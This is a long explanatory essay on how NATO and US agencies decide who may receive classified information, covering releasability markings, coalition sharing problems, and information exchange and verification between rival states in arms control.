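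The secretary then checks that Switzerland can be trusted to protect the study. The normal basis is a security agreement with NATO, together with a survey in which the NATO Office of Security has found the country's protection good enough. There are three alternatives, which rely on assurances:

| Basis for release | Who gives the assurance | Who has checked the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Security agreement with NATO | The recipient state, in the agreement | NATO Office of Security, in a survey |
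| Security Assurance for an operational need | The recipient state | No NATO survey required |
| Written Security Assurance through a sponsor | The recipient state, through a NATO member | Presumably the sponsor |
| Sponsor's assurance | The sponsoring NATO member | The sponsor |

The directive allows the recipient to give a Security Assurance without a sponsor only in exceptional circumstances, to support an operational requirement that the Council or the Military Committee has endorsed. It lists protecting troops as one example. The wording is unclear about whether the routes through a sponsor are also limited to exceptional cases.

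In the written version, the recipient promises to protect NATO's information at least as strictly as it must protect the sponsor's secrets of the same level under their security agreement. If Switzerland had no agreement with NATO, for example, it might rely on one with Norway. The other members would then depend on Norway's judgement of Swiss security, possibly without seeing the evidence behind it, because the directive does not require Norway to share it.

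Even if Switzerland passes these checks, the committee must still decide whether to release the study. NATO takes decisions by consensus, so any member can block the release. Germany's representative must get any approval the German government requires for the German material. The members can agree at a meeting or by silence procedure, in which a proposal passes unless someone objects before a deadline. There must be a written record of the approval. If a committee refuses, Norway can take the request to the next level and ultimately to the Council.

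Before the study goes to Bern, the committee must make sure staff have removed anything Switzerland doesn't need. NATO bodies record everything classified NATO CONFIDENTIAL or above that they give to non-members, and report to a central registry in Brussels at least every six months. Any member government can ask the registry for details. Norway's allies could therefore find out later which documents Switzerland had received, even if they had paid little attention to the request at the time.

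NATO SECRET is usually the highest classification that partners can receive. NATO sets minimum standards for how non-members handle information at that level and below, but it has no equivalent standards for them at COSMIC TOP SECRET.

Similar rules apply to companies. If a NATO contract gives a Swiss company classified information, NATO treats that as a release to a non-member, and the originator has to consent. But if a Norwegian company wants to hire a Swiss citizen for a job that requires access to NATO secrets, Norway's security authority handles the clearance and decides whether to grant access. The employee may then read what the job requires, but the Swiss government gains no access.

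### The agreement with the European Union

The European Union posed a more awkward problem because its membership only partly overlaps with NATO's. A NATO handbook (2006) lists 26 member countries, 19 of which were among the EU's 25 members at the time. If NATO gave the EU a document, it was unclear which of the other six EU members could read it.

NATO and the EU had shared classified information under an interim exchange of letters since July 2000. In March 2003 they signed a full agreement, which helped the EU run its own crisis operations with NATO's support. The Council of the European Union's *Agreement between the European Union and the North Atlantic Treaty Organisation* (2003) is a late draft of it, dated 5 February. NATO's members had until close of business on 7 February to object to the last changes.

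Article 5 of the draft allows the receiving organisation to pass information to any NATO member, and to any other EU state that has joined Partnership for Peace and has a valid security agreement with NATO. Passing it to anyone else requires the consent of the side that provided it. NATO's 2012 directive applies the same test to requests from the EU.

In practice the rule excluded Cyprus and Malta, which joined the EU on 1 May 2004. Neither was in NATO or Partnership for Peace, which Malta had joined in 1995 and left the next year. EU leaders had accepted the exclusion in December 2002, before the agreement was signed. Austria, Finland, Ireland and Sweden, the other four EU states outside NATO, were in the partnership, so each could qualify with a valid security agreement.

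Malta returned to the partnership in 2008, which removed one of the two obstacles, but Cyprus stayed outside. Turkey, a NATO member, does not recognise the Cypriot government. Because NATO decides by consensus, Turkey can block both a partnership with Cyprus and consent to share a particular document. Cyprus's exclusion therefore has much more to do with this political dispute than with how well its officials protect documents.

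The exclusion also affected how the EU handled mail from NATO. Under the draft, the Council's chief registry officer receives it and forwards it to the member states only as Article 5 allows. In 2004 two governments could therefore sit in the Council but not read NATO papers that the other 23 might see. If the EU gave NATO a document, Turkey could receive it as a NATO member despite being outside the EU. Cyprus and Turkey could each see papers that the other could not, internal EU papers in Cyprus's case and NATO papers in Turkey's, so neither country's access included all of the other's.

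The terms for those who qualify are broader than for most partner states. The EU may receive information up to COSMIC TOP SECRET, although only the Council or the Military Committee can approve release at that level. NATO's security office uses an annual report to keep records of the top-level documents the EU holds. NATO can also request classified information from the EU, using a form on which it states its reasons and the intended readers.

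Before either side shares information under the draft, the security offices on both sides must agree that the receiver can protect it. Either side may leave with six months' notice but must keep protecting any information it has already received.

### What changed for Finland and Sweden

Finland joined NATO on 4 April 2023 and Sweden on 7 March 2024, after nearly three decades in Partnership for Peace. Their access had started to widen before they joined, when NATO brought both governments into its consultations on the war after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. From July 2022 they could attend alliance meetings as invitees but could not take part in decisions.

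Before they joined NATO, Finland and Sweden received its secrets only after a committee of member governments approved the release. They now receive NATO information on a need-to-know basis, without a release decision, and sit on the committees that decide what non-members may have. Finland joined eleven months before Sweden, and during that time it was among the governments deciding what NATO could release to Sweden.

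The usual ceiling of NATO SECRET no longer applies to them, and each may run its own registries for COSMIC TOP SECRET. The change was smaller for Sweden, which had already exchanged threat information at Top Secret in the signals intelligence group SIGINT Seniors Europe. To receive nuclear information, a new member must still join the 1964 ATOMAL agreement separately.

The members' agreement and NATO's directives, including the rules on reporting leaks, now bind both countries directly. Both had long protected NATO documents under their partner agreements, so daily practice in their registries may have changed less than their legal position.

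Their companies benefited too. Before accession, a contractor on a NATO project needed the contracting authority's permission before negotiating a classified subcontract with a Swedish firm, and the contract counted as a release outside the alliance. A Swedish firm now competes as a company from a member state, although it may still be excluded from a programme that other members have restricted to themselves.

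Finland and Sweden also no longer need Partnership for Peace to receive NATO information through the EU. Austria, Cyprus, Ireland and Malta are now the only EU states outside NATO, and Cyprus had still not joined the partnership when Sweden entered the alliance.

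## Releasability markings and how a document carries its list of readers

American agencies list the permitted readers of an intelligence report on its pages and in front of its paragraphs, so that people who had no part in the decision to share it know who may read it. Without these markings, a clerk who forwards the report two years later would have no easy way to find out which governments the author had in mind.

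The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets out the rules for marking intelligence in its *Intelligence Community Markings System Register and Manual* (2016), which it approved for public release in July 2021. ODNI is supposed to revise the manual at least once a year, so officials probably work from a newer edition. Federal regulations still call for standard markings on classified information, according to the August 2026 text of eCFR's *Identification and Markings*.

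### How to read the markings

The line at the top and bottom of a page is called the banner line. One might read:

TOP SECRET//SI//REL TO USA, AUS, GBR

The classification comes first, in capitals and without abbreviation. A double slash begins each new category of marking, and a single slash separates two markings of the same category, as in SECRET//ORCON/NOFORN. SI, short for special intelligence, shows that the page contains signals intelligence, which needs protection beyond its classification level. The marking REL TO USA, AUS, GBR lists the United States, Australia and the United Kingdom as readers. Officials put the United States first, then other countries by three-letter code in alphabetical order, and finally any groups, most of which have four-letter codes.

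According to the Defense Security Service leaflet, the United States appears on its own list because some computer systems use the list to control automatically who may receive a document, and including the U.S. code ensures that cleared Americans do. ODNI also expects agencies' systems to reject information whose markings don't follow the manual, though agencies have up to a year to adapt to each change.

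Each paragraph, heading, table or bullet point has its own portion mark, a shorter label in parentheses before the text. A paragraph marked (S//REL TO USA, JPN) is Secret and can be shared with Japan, while one marked (TS//NF) is Top Secret and can't be shared with any foreigners. If a paragraph has the same country list as the banner, its portion mark can use REL without naming the countries. An analyst who copies that paragraph into another report has to write the countries out again, because the new banner may list different ones.

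Information from a foreign government is marked with that country's code. For example, (//GBR S//REL TO USA, CAN, GBR) marks a British Secret paragraph that Britain allows Canada to read. If the United States needs to hide the source country, officials replace the code with FGI, for "foreign government information". If even one paragraph is marked this way, the banner omits the names of all source countries. The French submarine sightings in the opening example might have been marked FGI.

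Group codes save space by replacing lists of countries. FVEY covers the Five Eyes, and ISAF covered the NATO-led force in Afghanistan. ODNI uses ACGU, which covers Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, in a sample marking for especially sensitive imaging techniques. Officials would have little need for a code that omits only New Zealand if they always treated the five countries alike, though the sample doesn't prove that New Zealand doesn't receive such material.

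### What each marking allows

| Marking | Foreign readers | Who decides on further sharing |
|---|---|---|
| NOFORN | None | The originator |
| REL TO | Listed states and groups, which may keep a copy | The originator |
| DISPLAY ONLY | Listed states and groups, which may see or hear the information but not keep a copy | The originator |
| RELIDO | None yet | A senior disclosure official, without asking the originator |
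| ORCON | Depends on the release marking beside it | The originator, often even inside the US government |

NOFORN excludes foreign governments and anyone who isn't an American citizen, including immigrants who live in the United States. The originator can still agree to release the information. Officials may put NOFORN on unclassified information too. A REL TO list has the effect of NOFORN for every country not on it. "REL TO USA" with no other country is not a valid marking, and a document with no foreign readers must be marked NOFORN instead.

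The DISPLAY ONLY marking means that information may be disclosed but not released. ODNI's *Application of Dissemination Controls*, its policy guidance on these markings, also requires a warning that nobody may reuse the information in other products.

RELIDO stands for "releasable by information disclosure official". The originator leaves decisions about foreign readers to a senior official whose job is to make them, a practice the guidance strongly encourages. An originator can also combine RELIDO with a list of countries, as in (S//REL TO USA, AUS/RELIDO), which releases a paragraph to Australia now and lets the official add other countries later.

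ORCON ("originator controlled") tightens the fairly loose rule on passing secrets between American agencies. An office that receives an ORCON report generally has to ask the originator before sending it beyond the original distribution. A milder version, ORCON-USGOV, gives advance approval for sharing within the whole executive branch, and for sharing finished analysis with the congressional intelligence committees. An author can't combine ORCON with RELIDO, presumably because RELIDO lets someone else make the release decision that ORCON reserves for the originator. When a report carries both ORCON and a REL TO list, the only foreign recipients approved to receive it are those on the original distribution, so a Canadian agency outside that distribution would apparently need fresh approval even if Canada is on the list.

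The list of readers can itself be sensitive. Shortly before the 2016 manual, some of the group codes were still Secret and NOFORN. When an originator clears a report for a new country, a disclosure officer may re-mark it before it leaves the US government, which ODNI says is done to protect intelligence relationships. The officer must keep a copy with the original markings. Australia might therefore receive a page that lists only itself and the United States, while the file copy in Washington lists six countries.

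### When a report has no release marking

American agencies have disagreed about what a missing release marking means. *The Basics of 'REL TO'* (2006), a leaked article from NSA's internal newsletter SIDtoday, told staff that under regulations issued in 1999, second parties could automatically receive signals intelligence marked neither NOFORN nor REL TO. Other classified material with no release marking could not go to any foreign partner. Australia could therefore receive a page headed TOP SECRET//SI but not one headed TOP SECRET, although the first needed more protection inside the United States.

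Even for signals intelligence, release to third parties required a REL TO list, a special exchange designator or a decision by a disclosure official. The absence of a marking was not enough. NSA's *New Release Caveat on the Way* (2005), another leaked article, describes the agency's assumption as broader, extending automatic release to third parties that had an exchange agreement with NSA. The exchange designators may explain the difference.

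According to the 2005 article, the Department of Defense treated all classified material as NOFORN unless it had a REL TO list. A typical NSA report was marked SECRET//SI and included, below a tear line, a version marked only SECRET for readers without clearance for signals intelligence. NSA meant both versions to be open to the same foreign partners. But once somebody detached the lower version, Defense Department rules made it NOFORN, so an Australian officer could read the full report but not the version without the sensitive material.

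A REL TO list on each tear line would have solved the problem, but NSA had never found a way to add one without revealing its foreign relationships. RELIDO was meant to solve it instead. The intelligence agencies and the Defense Department would both recognise the marking, so a department disclosure officer could release the lower part of a report without going back to NSA. The agency hoped to receive fewer release requests and write fewer reports with several tear lines.

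The 2016 manual reduces the problem by requiring an explicit release marking on every classified report of finished analysis. Analysts still reuse older and unmarked material, and for that ODNI sets defaults:

| Classified material with no release marking | How analysts must mark it |
|---|---|
| Created since 28 June 2010, with no other restriction | RELIDO |
| Created since 28 June 2010, with another restriction such as ORCON | NOFORN |
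| Created before 28 June 2010 | NOFORN |
| Supplied by a foreign government | NOFORN |

SI does not count as a restriction for this purpose. An unmarked TOP SECRET//SI paragraph from 2015 would therefore become RELIDO, and a disclosure official would have to approve its release to Australia. This is more restrictive than the automatic release NSA described in 2006. For material other than finished analysis, however, officials must follow the terms on which they received it and use these defaults only if they don't know those terms. NSA's standing arrangements with its second parties could still let it share unmarked intercepts with them.

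The Defense Department's position has softened, at least on paper. Its leaflet on NOFORN and REL TO explains that a disclosure official may decide whether to release military intelligence that isn't marked NOFORN. Outside intelligence, staff may use NOFORN only on naval nuclear propulsion information and on the document that sets out national disclosure policy. The department's *DoD Information Security Program* (2012) allows restrictive markings "only where clearly warranted". When a document has no label, someone now usually has to decide whether to release it, though the intelligence agencies still withhold unlabeled documents from before mid-2010 by default.

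### How a banner adds up its paragraphs

The banner has to be safe for the whole document, so a state can appear in it only if every paragraph is open to that state. Officials call the calculation "roll-up". Take a report with three Secret paragraphs:

| Paragraph | Portion mark | Foreign readers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (S//REL TO USA, FVEY) | Australia, Canada, New Zealand, United Kingdom |
| 2 | (S//REL TO USA, AUS, GBR) | Australia, United Kingdom |
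| 3 | (S//REL TO USA, DEU, GBR) | Germany, United Kingdom |

If L₁, L₂ and L₃ are the three lists, each including the United States, the list for the whole report is what they have in common:

L₁ ∩ L₂ ∩ L₃ = {United States, United Kingdom}

The banner reads SECRET//REL TO USA, GBR. If the author adds a fourth paragraph marked (S//NF), no foreign state may read all four paragraphs, so the banner becomes SECRET//NOFORN.

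After an official separates the three original paragraphs, each is still open to the same countries as before. Britain may have all three, Australia the first two, Canada and New Zealand only the first, and Germany only the third. Neither Australia's extract nor Germany's contains the other, so access to even this short report doesn't fit nested tiers.

A report can also become NOFORN when none of its paragraphs is marked NOFORN. If the third paragraph were open only to Germany and the first two stayed as they are, no foreign state would be on all three lists, so the report would be NOFORN. It would also be NOFORN if one paragraph were marked REL TO USA, AUS and another RELIDO, because nobody has yet decided whether Australia may read the second.

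Group codes also cause some of these results. In the example above, officials had to expand FVEY into its five members to find Britain. ODNI allows this for FVEY and for the codes of two smaller groups, ACGU and TEYE. In one of its samples, a paragraph releasable to FVEY and another releasable to ISAF, the force in Afghanistan, produce a NOFORN banner, apparently because the two codes, as written, have no value in common. All of the Five Eyes had troops in ISAF.

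Adding a paragraph to a report can remove countries from the banner's list but never add them, so longer reports tend to be open to fewer allies. Suppose each paragraph has an independent 95 per cent chance of being open to a particular ally. A ten-paragraph report would be open to that ally about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰), and a forty-paragraph report only about 13 per cent (0.95⁴⁰). Paragraphs on the same subject tend to have similar lists, so the true effect is probably smaller.

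The banner's classification level is determined separately and is the highest level in the document. A report might have one Top Secret paragraph open to the Five Eyes and one Secret paragraph closed to foreigners. Its banner would read TOP SECRET//NOFORN, even though neither paragraph has that marking. Someone who sees only the banner could easily conclude that none of the report can be shared with allies.

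The same rule applies within a paragraph, so if Japan is not allowed to read one sentence, the whole paragraph must be withheld from Japan. ODNI therefore tells writers to keep restricted and unrestricted information in separate paragraphs as far as they can.

### Thinner versions for wider groups

Portion marks let officials release some paragraphs of a report and withhold others. A tear line goes further, because the author rewrites the information for readers who should know less. ORCON reports must include a tear line or something similar to keep material about sources and methods separate from the substance.

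Here is how it might have worked in Afghanistan in 2012. NSA intercepts a call in which an insurgent commander orders an attack on a convoy. The example is invented, but the markings follow the manual's format:

| Version | Marking | What the reader learns | What the author has removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full report | TOP SECRET//SI//NOFORN | How NSA got into the phone network, the commander's words, and the warning | Nothing |
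| Five Eyes | TOP SECRET//SI//REL TO USA, FVEY | The commander's words and the warning | The method of access |
| Coalition | SECRET//REL TO USA, ISAF | Who plans to attack, where and at what hour | The quotation and any sign of an intercept |
| Afghan army | SECRET//REL TO USA, AFG, ISAF | That insurgents may attack convoys on a certain road this week | The commander's name and the exact hour |

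The first cut protects a technique that NSA may want to use again and that the UKUSA agreement lets it withhold. The second hides that the warning came from a phone call, because a commander who learned this would stop using the phone. The last removes details that look harmless, such as the hour. If only the commander and two others knew it, they would realize from a leak that someone was listening.

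For this one report the tiers do nest, since each version contains everything in the version below it. But a reader further out loses the evidence for the conclusion as well as detail. A Polish officer with the coalition version can't tell whether the warning rests on the commander's own words or on a rumour from a paid informant, so he has to rely on the judgement of the American who wrote it.

Cutting down a finished report for release takes time because an official has to approve each version. The alternative is to write the releasable version from the start and keep the sensitive parts in a separate report. American officials call this "write-to-release" or "write-for-release".

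### NOFORN in Afghanistan and Iraq

Policy required American forces in Afghanistan to prepare all the tactical information they collected there in a form they could release to the coalition. The DoD Inspector General's *Improvements Needed in Sharing Tactical Intelligence with the International Security Assistance Force-Afghanistan* (July 2011) examined how well this worked, using the Polish Battle Group as its case study. The group came from the same contingent that had stayed outside the signals intelligence coalition of nine.

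The inspectors found that obstacles to sharing had existed for years, and that information was no longer tactically useful by the time officials authorised its release. They blamed poor training, outdated disclosure rules and the lack of a common register of human sources, which the allies needed to keep their intelligence officers from interfering with each other's work. They made seven recommendations, including standard training in write-for-release, tear lines and classification markings, and a check on whether American forces followed the policy on releasable formats. Defence officials agreed to four or offered acceptable alternatives, and rejected one outright.

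Five years later, the DoD Inspector General (2016) found similar trouble in Operation Inherent Resolve, the American-led campaign against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. Officials applied the marking rules inconsistently, so partner countries didn't receive classified military information in time. The inspectors wanted yearly department-wide training that covered NOFORN and write-for-release. The report itself was marked SECRET//NOFORN, so the partner countries could not read it in full, and many details are redacted from the public version.

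Part of the delay came from the process for granting exceptions to national disclosure policy, not from labels. President Obama authorised military action on 7 August 2014, but US Central Command, which ran the campaign, did not request an exception until 5 November. The interagency committee in charge of the policy can grant exceptions only by unanimous vote. It recorded a decision, apparently on the same request, on 19 December, 44 days after the request and 134 days after Obama's authorisation. In October, even an analyst who had marked every paragraph correctly could not have released information above a partner's permitted level.

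The inspectors' summaries support the complaint about delay better than the wider complaint that Americans overuse NOFORN. Neither summary includes the number of documents wrongly given that marking. Counting NOFORN banners wouldn't measure overuse either, because a banner doesn't necessarily reflect an originator's decision that no foreigner should read the material. A document can also get the banner without anyone making that judgment, for example because an analyst reused a paragraph from before 2010 or because no country was common to every list in the roll-up.

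Security officers can reply that a cautious default protects sources. Protecting sources and methods is one of the stated aims of the marking system, and wrongly sharing a paragraph is harder to correct than wrongly withholding it. If an analyst marks a paragraph NOFORN by mistake, the originator can release it later. A paragraph mistakenly sent to thirty governments can't be recalled, and if it exposes an informant, that person may be killed before anyone notices the mistake. An analyst who isn't trained in foreign disclosure also has little way of knowing which ally would put a source at risk.

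This is a good argument for caution with a report on how an agency collects intelligence, or with an assessment that will be just as useful in a month. It is much weaker for a warning about tomorrow's convoy, because a release next week comes too late and the allied soldiers on the road bear the risk. The original decision may also go unchallenged. ODNI allows any authorised holder of a document to dispute its markings, but a Polish officer who never received the document isn't a holder and may not know it exists.

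RELIDO is a reasonable compromise between the two positions, since it withholds the information from foreign readers for now without requiring the author to refuse anyone. But it depends on a trained official being available to decide quickly. In 2016 the inspectors found that the Defense Department had no system for tracking its foreign disclosure officers, no standard training for them and no professional structure for the job.

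## What rival states exchanged, from the 1960s to 2023

From the 1960s, Washington and Moscow exchanged a good deal, including missile counts, inspection visits and advice on keeping nuclear weapons and materials safe. They did so even though a rival may use what it learns against the state that disclosed it. An ally with weak safeguards can improve them by vetting more of its staff, buying better safes and letting inspectors check its registries, but these steps would not make a rival a suitable recipient. The KGB would probably have guarded an American war plan as carefully as any ally did, and Moscow could still have acted on it.

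### A simple disclosure rule

A state should share a piece of information when

B > pL + H

B is the benefit to the sharing state, including anything it gets in return. The chance that the recipient lets the information leak is p, and L is the loss if that happens. H is the expected harm from the recipient's own use of the information. The rule is only an illustration, since officials don't put numbers on these things. The figures below are made up and concern an American study of weaknesses in a naval radar, with L set at 100.

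| Recipient | B | p | pL | H | B − pL − H | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 10 | 2% | 2 | 1 | 7 | Share |
| Partner | 6 | 5% | 5 | 2 | −1 | Withhold |
| Partner with better safeguards | 6 | 2% | 2 | 2 | 2 | Share |
| Rival | 4 | 5% | 5 | 40 | −41 | Withhold |
| Rival with perfect safeguards | 4 | 0% | 0 | 40 | −36 | Withhold |

Better safeguards change the decision to share with the partner because they cut the expected loss from leaks. They make little difference to the decision to share with the rival, whose own navy could use the study to jam American radars. Most of what NATO asks of a partner, such as registries and security surveys, lowers p, the chance of a leak, but not H, the expected harm from the recipient's own use of the information. A promise not to misuse the information would lower H only if the state sharing it believed the promise.

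The result for a rival can still change with the information shared. Suppose the United States has an idea for preventing unauthorized nuclear launches. It might value Soviet use of the idea at 20, since a stray missile could land on an American city. A leak would do almost no harm, and H, the harm Moscow could do with the idea, might be 3, so sharing would have a net value of about 17. H can also fall if officials reduce the information to a single harmless fact or if the two states become less hostile.

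### Why rivals rarely accept inspections

Arms control often requires a state to show a rival that it is keeping its promises. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that the access needed to prove this may also expose the state that grants it. An inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also sees its guards, its layout and whatever else is stored there.

In their model, one state may try to arm in secret while another watches. An attempt costs k and succeeds in a given round with probability λ, and a success becomes known at once. If the attempt fails, monitoring catches it with probability τ. The state that might cheat will keep to a deal only if it expects to lose at least as much by cheating as it would gain:

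δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

S is the value the deal creates for the two sides compared with its collapse, and it is the most the watching state can offer as a reward. G is what the other state gains from arming successfully, also compared with collapse. δ is slightly below 1 because later rewards count for slightly less than present ones.

With invented values of 1 for δ, 0.2 for λ, 10 for S, 40 for G and 1 for k, the right side is 7 and the left side is 2 + 8τ, so monitoring has to catch at least 62.5 per cent of failed attempts. If satellites and spies can do that, the two states can make a deal without inspectors, but if they catch only 40 per cent, the watched state has to let inspectors in.

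But beyond some level of openness, the watching state would learn so much that it would rather attack or build more weapons than keep the deal. If that level is 80 per cent in the example, any monitoring between 62.5 and 80 per cent will work. If it is 50 per cent, no deal is possible. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off, and it is the H term of the disclosure rule applied to inspections. Their model implies that without the trade-off, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

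The trade-off is worse for weapons that are small, quick to make or easy to mistake for civilian goods, because inspectors need more access. It is also worse if a site holds other secrets. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning that material into weapons. Inspectors could monitor the first ban at a few large reactors and enrichment plants, but they might have to search many military bases to monitor the second, looking for work that resembles ordinary explosives testing.

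### The evidence and its critics

Iraq is their clearest case. By 1996 Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons of mass destruction programmes, but Iraq kept obstructing inspectors. Most of the obstruction involved his palaces and the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes and protected him personally. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors would threaten the regime. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide.

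Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Spies and newspapers could follow the construction of a battleship for years, so the naval treaties didn't need inspectors. Limits on aircraft would have needed them, because factories could switch from civilian to military production. Britain resisted inspections, partly because they would have revealed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", and France might then have doubted Britain's promise to help defend it against Germany.

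Cold War talks on a freeze failed in 1964, but the later Strategic Arms Limitation Talks succeeded. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which by the time of the later talks could be used to count missile silos without the other side's permission.

These cases show that officials worried about inspections in very different settings. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the three arms races made up almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the spending better inspections could have prevented. Officials who oppose a treaty for other reasons may also use espionage as a convenient objection, although the Iraqi recordings are harder to explain this way because Saddam's circle was talking in private.

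Other scholars put politics first. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, accepts that sharing proof without inviting espionage is difficult, but argues that scholars must first ask why adversaries do or don't negotiate. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, explains arms control as part of a wider effort by the superpowers to prevent war and contain challenges to their dominance. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, argues that governments pursue disarmament, stability and military advantage together, as the Nixon administration did in the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Coe and Vaynman reply that such motives don't explain why agreements are rare, since even a government that wants superiority should prefer to get it cheaply.

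The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute, is more sceptical. It doubts that hostile states will limit the capabilities they consider critical. In the model this wouldn't matter, because good enough monitoring can deter even a state that badly wants to cheat. But the institute also complains that Washington is reluctant to act when it finds violations, for fear of damaging the negotiations. This objection is more serious, because the model assumes that a state caught cheating will suffer for it, and without a credible threat of punishment even perfect inspections wouldn't deter cheating.

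Wolfsthal (2020), in *Why Arms Control?*, writes that verified agreements arguably kept the nuclear arms race from getting worse, which can be true even though such agreements are rare. The trade-off probably explains the form of inspections better than it explains why there are so few treaties.

### Counting missiles without learning how they work

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Unlike missiles in silos, these travelled on mobile launchers that could move at night, so satellites weren't enough to verify the ban. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn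 about stealth technology, radar and industrial processes.

The solution was to let inspectors see less. Each side let the other station inspectors outside one missile factory, at Votkinsk in Russia and at Magna in Utah. Votkinsk still made a permitted long-range missile, one stage of which looked much like part of a banned one. According to Coe and Vaynman, the Americans devised a sensor that would reveal whether a missile leaving the plant was banned, but not how a permitted one worked. The sensor was an X-ray machine at the factory gate. American officials knew the Soviet Union could hide some violations under these rules, and accepted the risk.

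The Soviet change of mind about inspections fits the theory less well. By 1986 political leaders in Moscow had concluded that the military was resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Soviet bases held much the same secrets as before, but Mikhail Gorbachev's government took a different view of the danger of revealing them. Coe and Vaynman count this as a milder trade-off, though it also supports political explanations of arms control.

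The strategic arms reduction treaties, START I of 1991 and New START of 2010, made exchange between rivals routine. Under New START, each side gave the other a full set of data on its long-range missiles, bombers and launchers twice a year. In between, each sent notifications, for example when a missile left the factory or moved to another base. The messages went through special centres in Washington and Moscow that the two governments had agreed in 1987 to set up.

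Each side could also make up to 18 inspections a year. An American team at a Russian base could pick a missile and ask to see how many warheads it carried. Russian crews covered the warheads before opening the front of the missile, so the Americans could count them without seeing their shape. If the Russians declared an object on the missile non-nuclear, the Americans could check it with a neutron detector.

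By February 2023 the United States and Russia had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications under New START, according to the US State Department. A Russian planner gained little from knowing that a particular American missile had moved to a maintenance depot, and the United States received the same kind of information in return. The Biden administration extended the treaty for five years in 2021 without conditions, according to CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*. But inspections had stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and in June the United States stopped sending its own notifications.

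### Information barriers

Covers hide a warhead's shape, but inspectors can't tell whether the object underneath is a real warhead. Future treaties might require proof that it is, for instance if two states agreed to dismantle warheads instead of just taking them off missiles. A radiation detector could provide that proof, but a full reading might also reveal the amount and arrangement of plutonium in the weapon.

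An information barrier is equipment that takes the sensitive measurement and shows the inspector only whether the object passed. Suppose Russia presents a sealed container that it says holds plutonium from a warhead. The procedure could work like this:

1. The two sides agree on tests in advance. The container passes if it holds more than 2 kilograms of plutonium, and if the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1, which is typical of weapons-grade material.
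2. A shielded detector measures the radiation from the container, and a computer inside the same shielding works out the mass and the ratio.
3. The computer lights a green lamp if the container passes both tests and a red one if it fails either, and then erases the measurements.

If the container holds 3.5 kilograms with a ratio of 0.06, the inspector sees only a green light. He learns that the mass is above one threshold and the ratio is below another, but neither exact figure. Russia treats the exact composition of its weapons plutonium as secret, so withholding these figures matters to Moscow as well as to warhead designers.

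Trusting the box is the harder problem. The host fears that the inspector's country has hidden a transmitter or memory chip in it, while the inspector fears that the host has built it to always show green. One answer is to build several identical units and let the inspector choose one for the measurement and another to take apart. The inspector can also test the equipment on material that both sides understand. Even if the box works properly, a plain lump of plutonium would pass its two tests. Comparing the object with a reference warhead of the same type would provide stronger evidence, but the inspector would first have to be sure that the reference warhead was genuine.

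American laboratories demonstrated such a system to Russian officials at Los Alamos in 2000. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, had worked on the idea since 1996, but their joint project ended in 2002 without a monitoring agreement. A Russian laboratory demonstrated its own version in 2009. Britain and Norway also tested the method from 2007, to see whether a state without nuclear weapons could check a warhead without learning how to build one. No arms treaty had adopted information barriers for warheads by 2023, though proposals for verifying AI agreements have since borrowed the idea.

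### Locks for Soviet weapons

In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks, known as permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons in Europe. A soldier or terrorist who seized one of these weapons could not arm it without the right code. The United States also had an interest in similar locks on Soviet weapons, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could kill Americans and start a war.

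That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the locks in a speech at the University of Michigan, partly in the hope that Moscow would hear of them and adopt them too. The United States disclosed the idea and its purpose but kept the designs secret. The Soviet Union later fitted its own locks, though it's hard to establish how much the American hints influenced them.

Sharing even the idea carried some risk, because a rival that trusts its locks may spread its weapons more widely or keep them readier to fire. American officials evidently thought the danger of an unauthorised launch was greater.

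The United States was less willing to help China. The New York Times reported in 2007 that China had asked for help with such locks in the 1990s, and that the Clinton administration refused because it feared revealing too much about American warhead design. A general description of a lock reveals little, but advice on fitting one inside a particular warhead may require both sides to discuss how the warhead works.

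The political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines this difference in *Keep your enemies safer*, a study of when states help rivals make nuclear weapons safer. He argues that states can share a simple technology with a rival without much contact, while a complex one requires experts to work together and pass on unwritten knowledge. Such cooperation depends on trust between the scientists and gives them more chances to reveal something they shouldn't.

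### Securing Russian nuclear material

After the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, Russia had hundreds of tonnes of plutonium and highly enriched uranium, often kept behind poor fences and tracked on paper. The Soviet system had relied on closed cities and the secret police to protect this material, and both were weakening. In 1992 a worker at a plant in Podolsk, near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium in small amounts before police caught him by chance.

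In late 1991, Congress authorised money to help secure Soviet weapons, in a law sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Directors of the American and Russian weapons laboratories visited each other in February 1992. From 1994, their scientists worked together directly on securing nuclear material, starting at a few sites such as the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow. The United States provided money and expertise to help install fences, alarms, radiation detectors at the gates and computerised records of the material inside.

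This went much further than the locks. American specialists saw how Russia guarded some of its nuclear material and where the gaps were, which a rival could use to plan a theft or an attack. It was possible because Russia needed the money, both governments feared that material would reach terrorists or another state, and the rivalry had eased a great deal. In the disclosure rule, B had risen and H had fallen on both sides.

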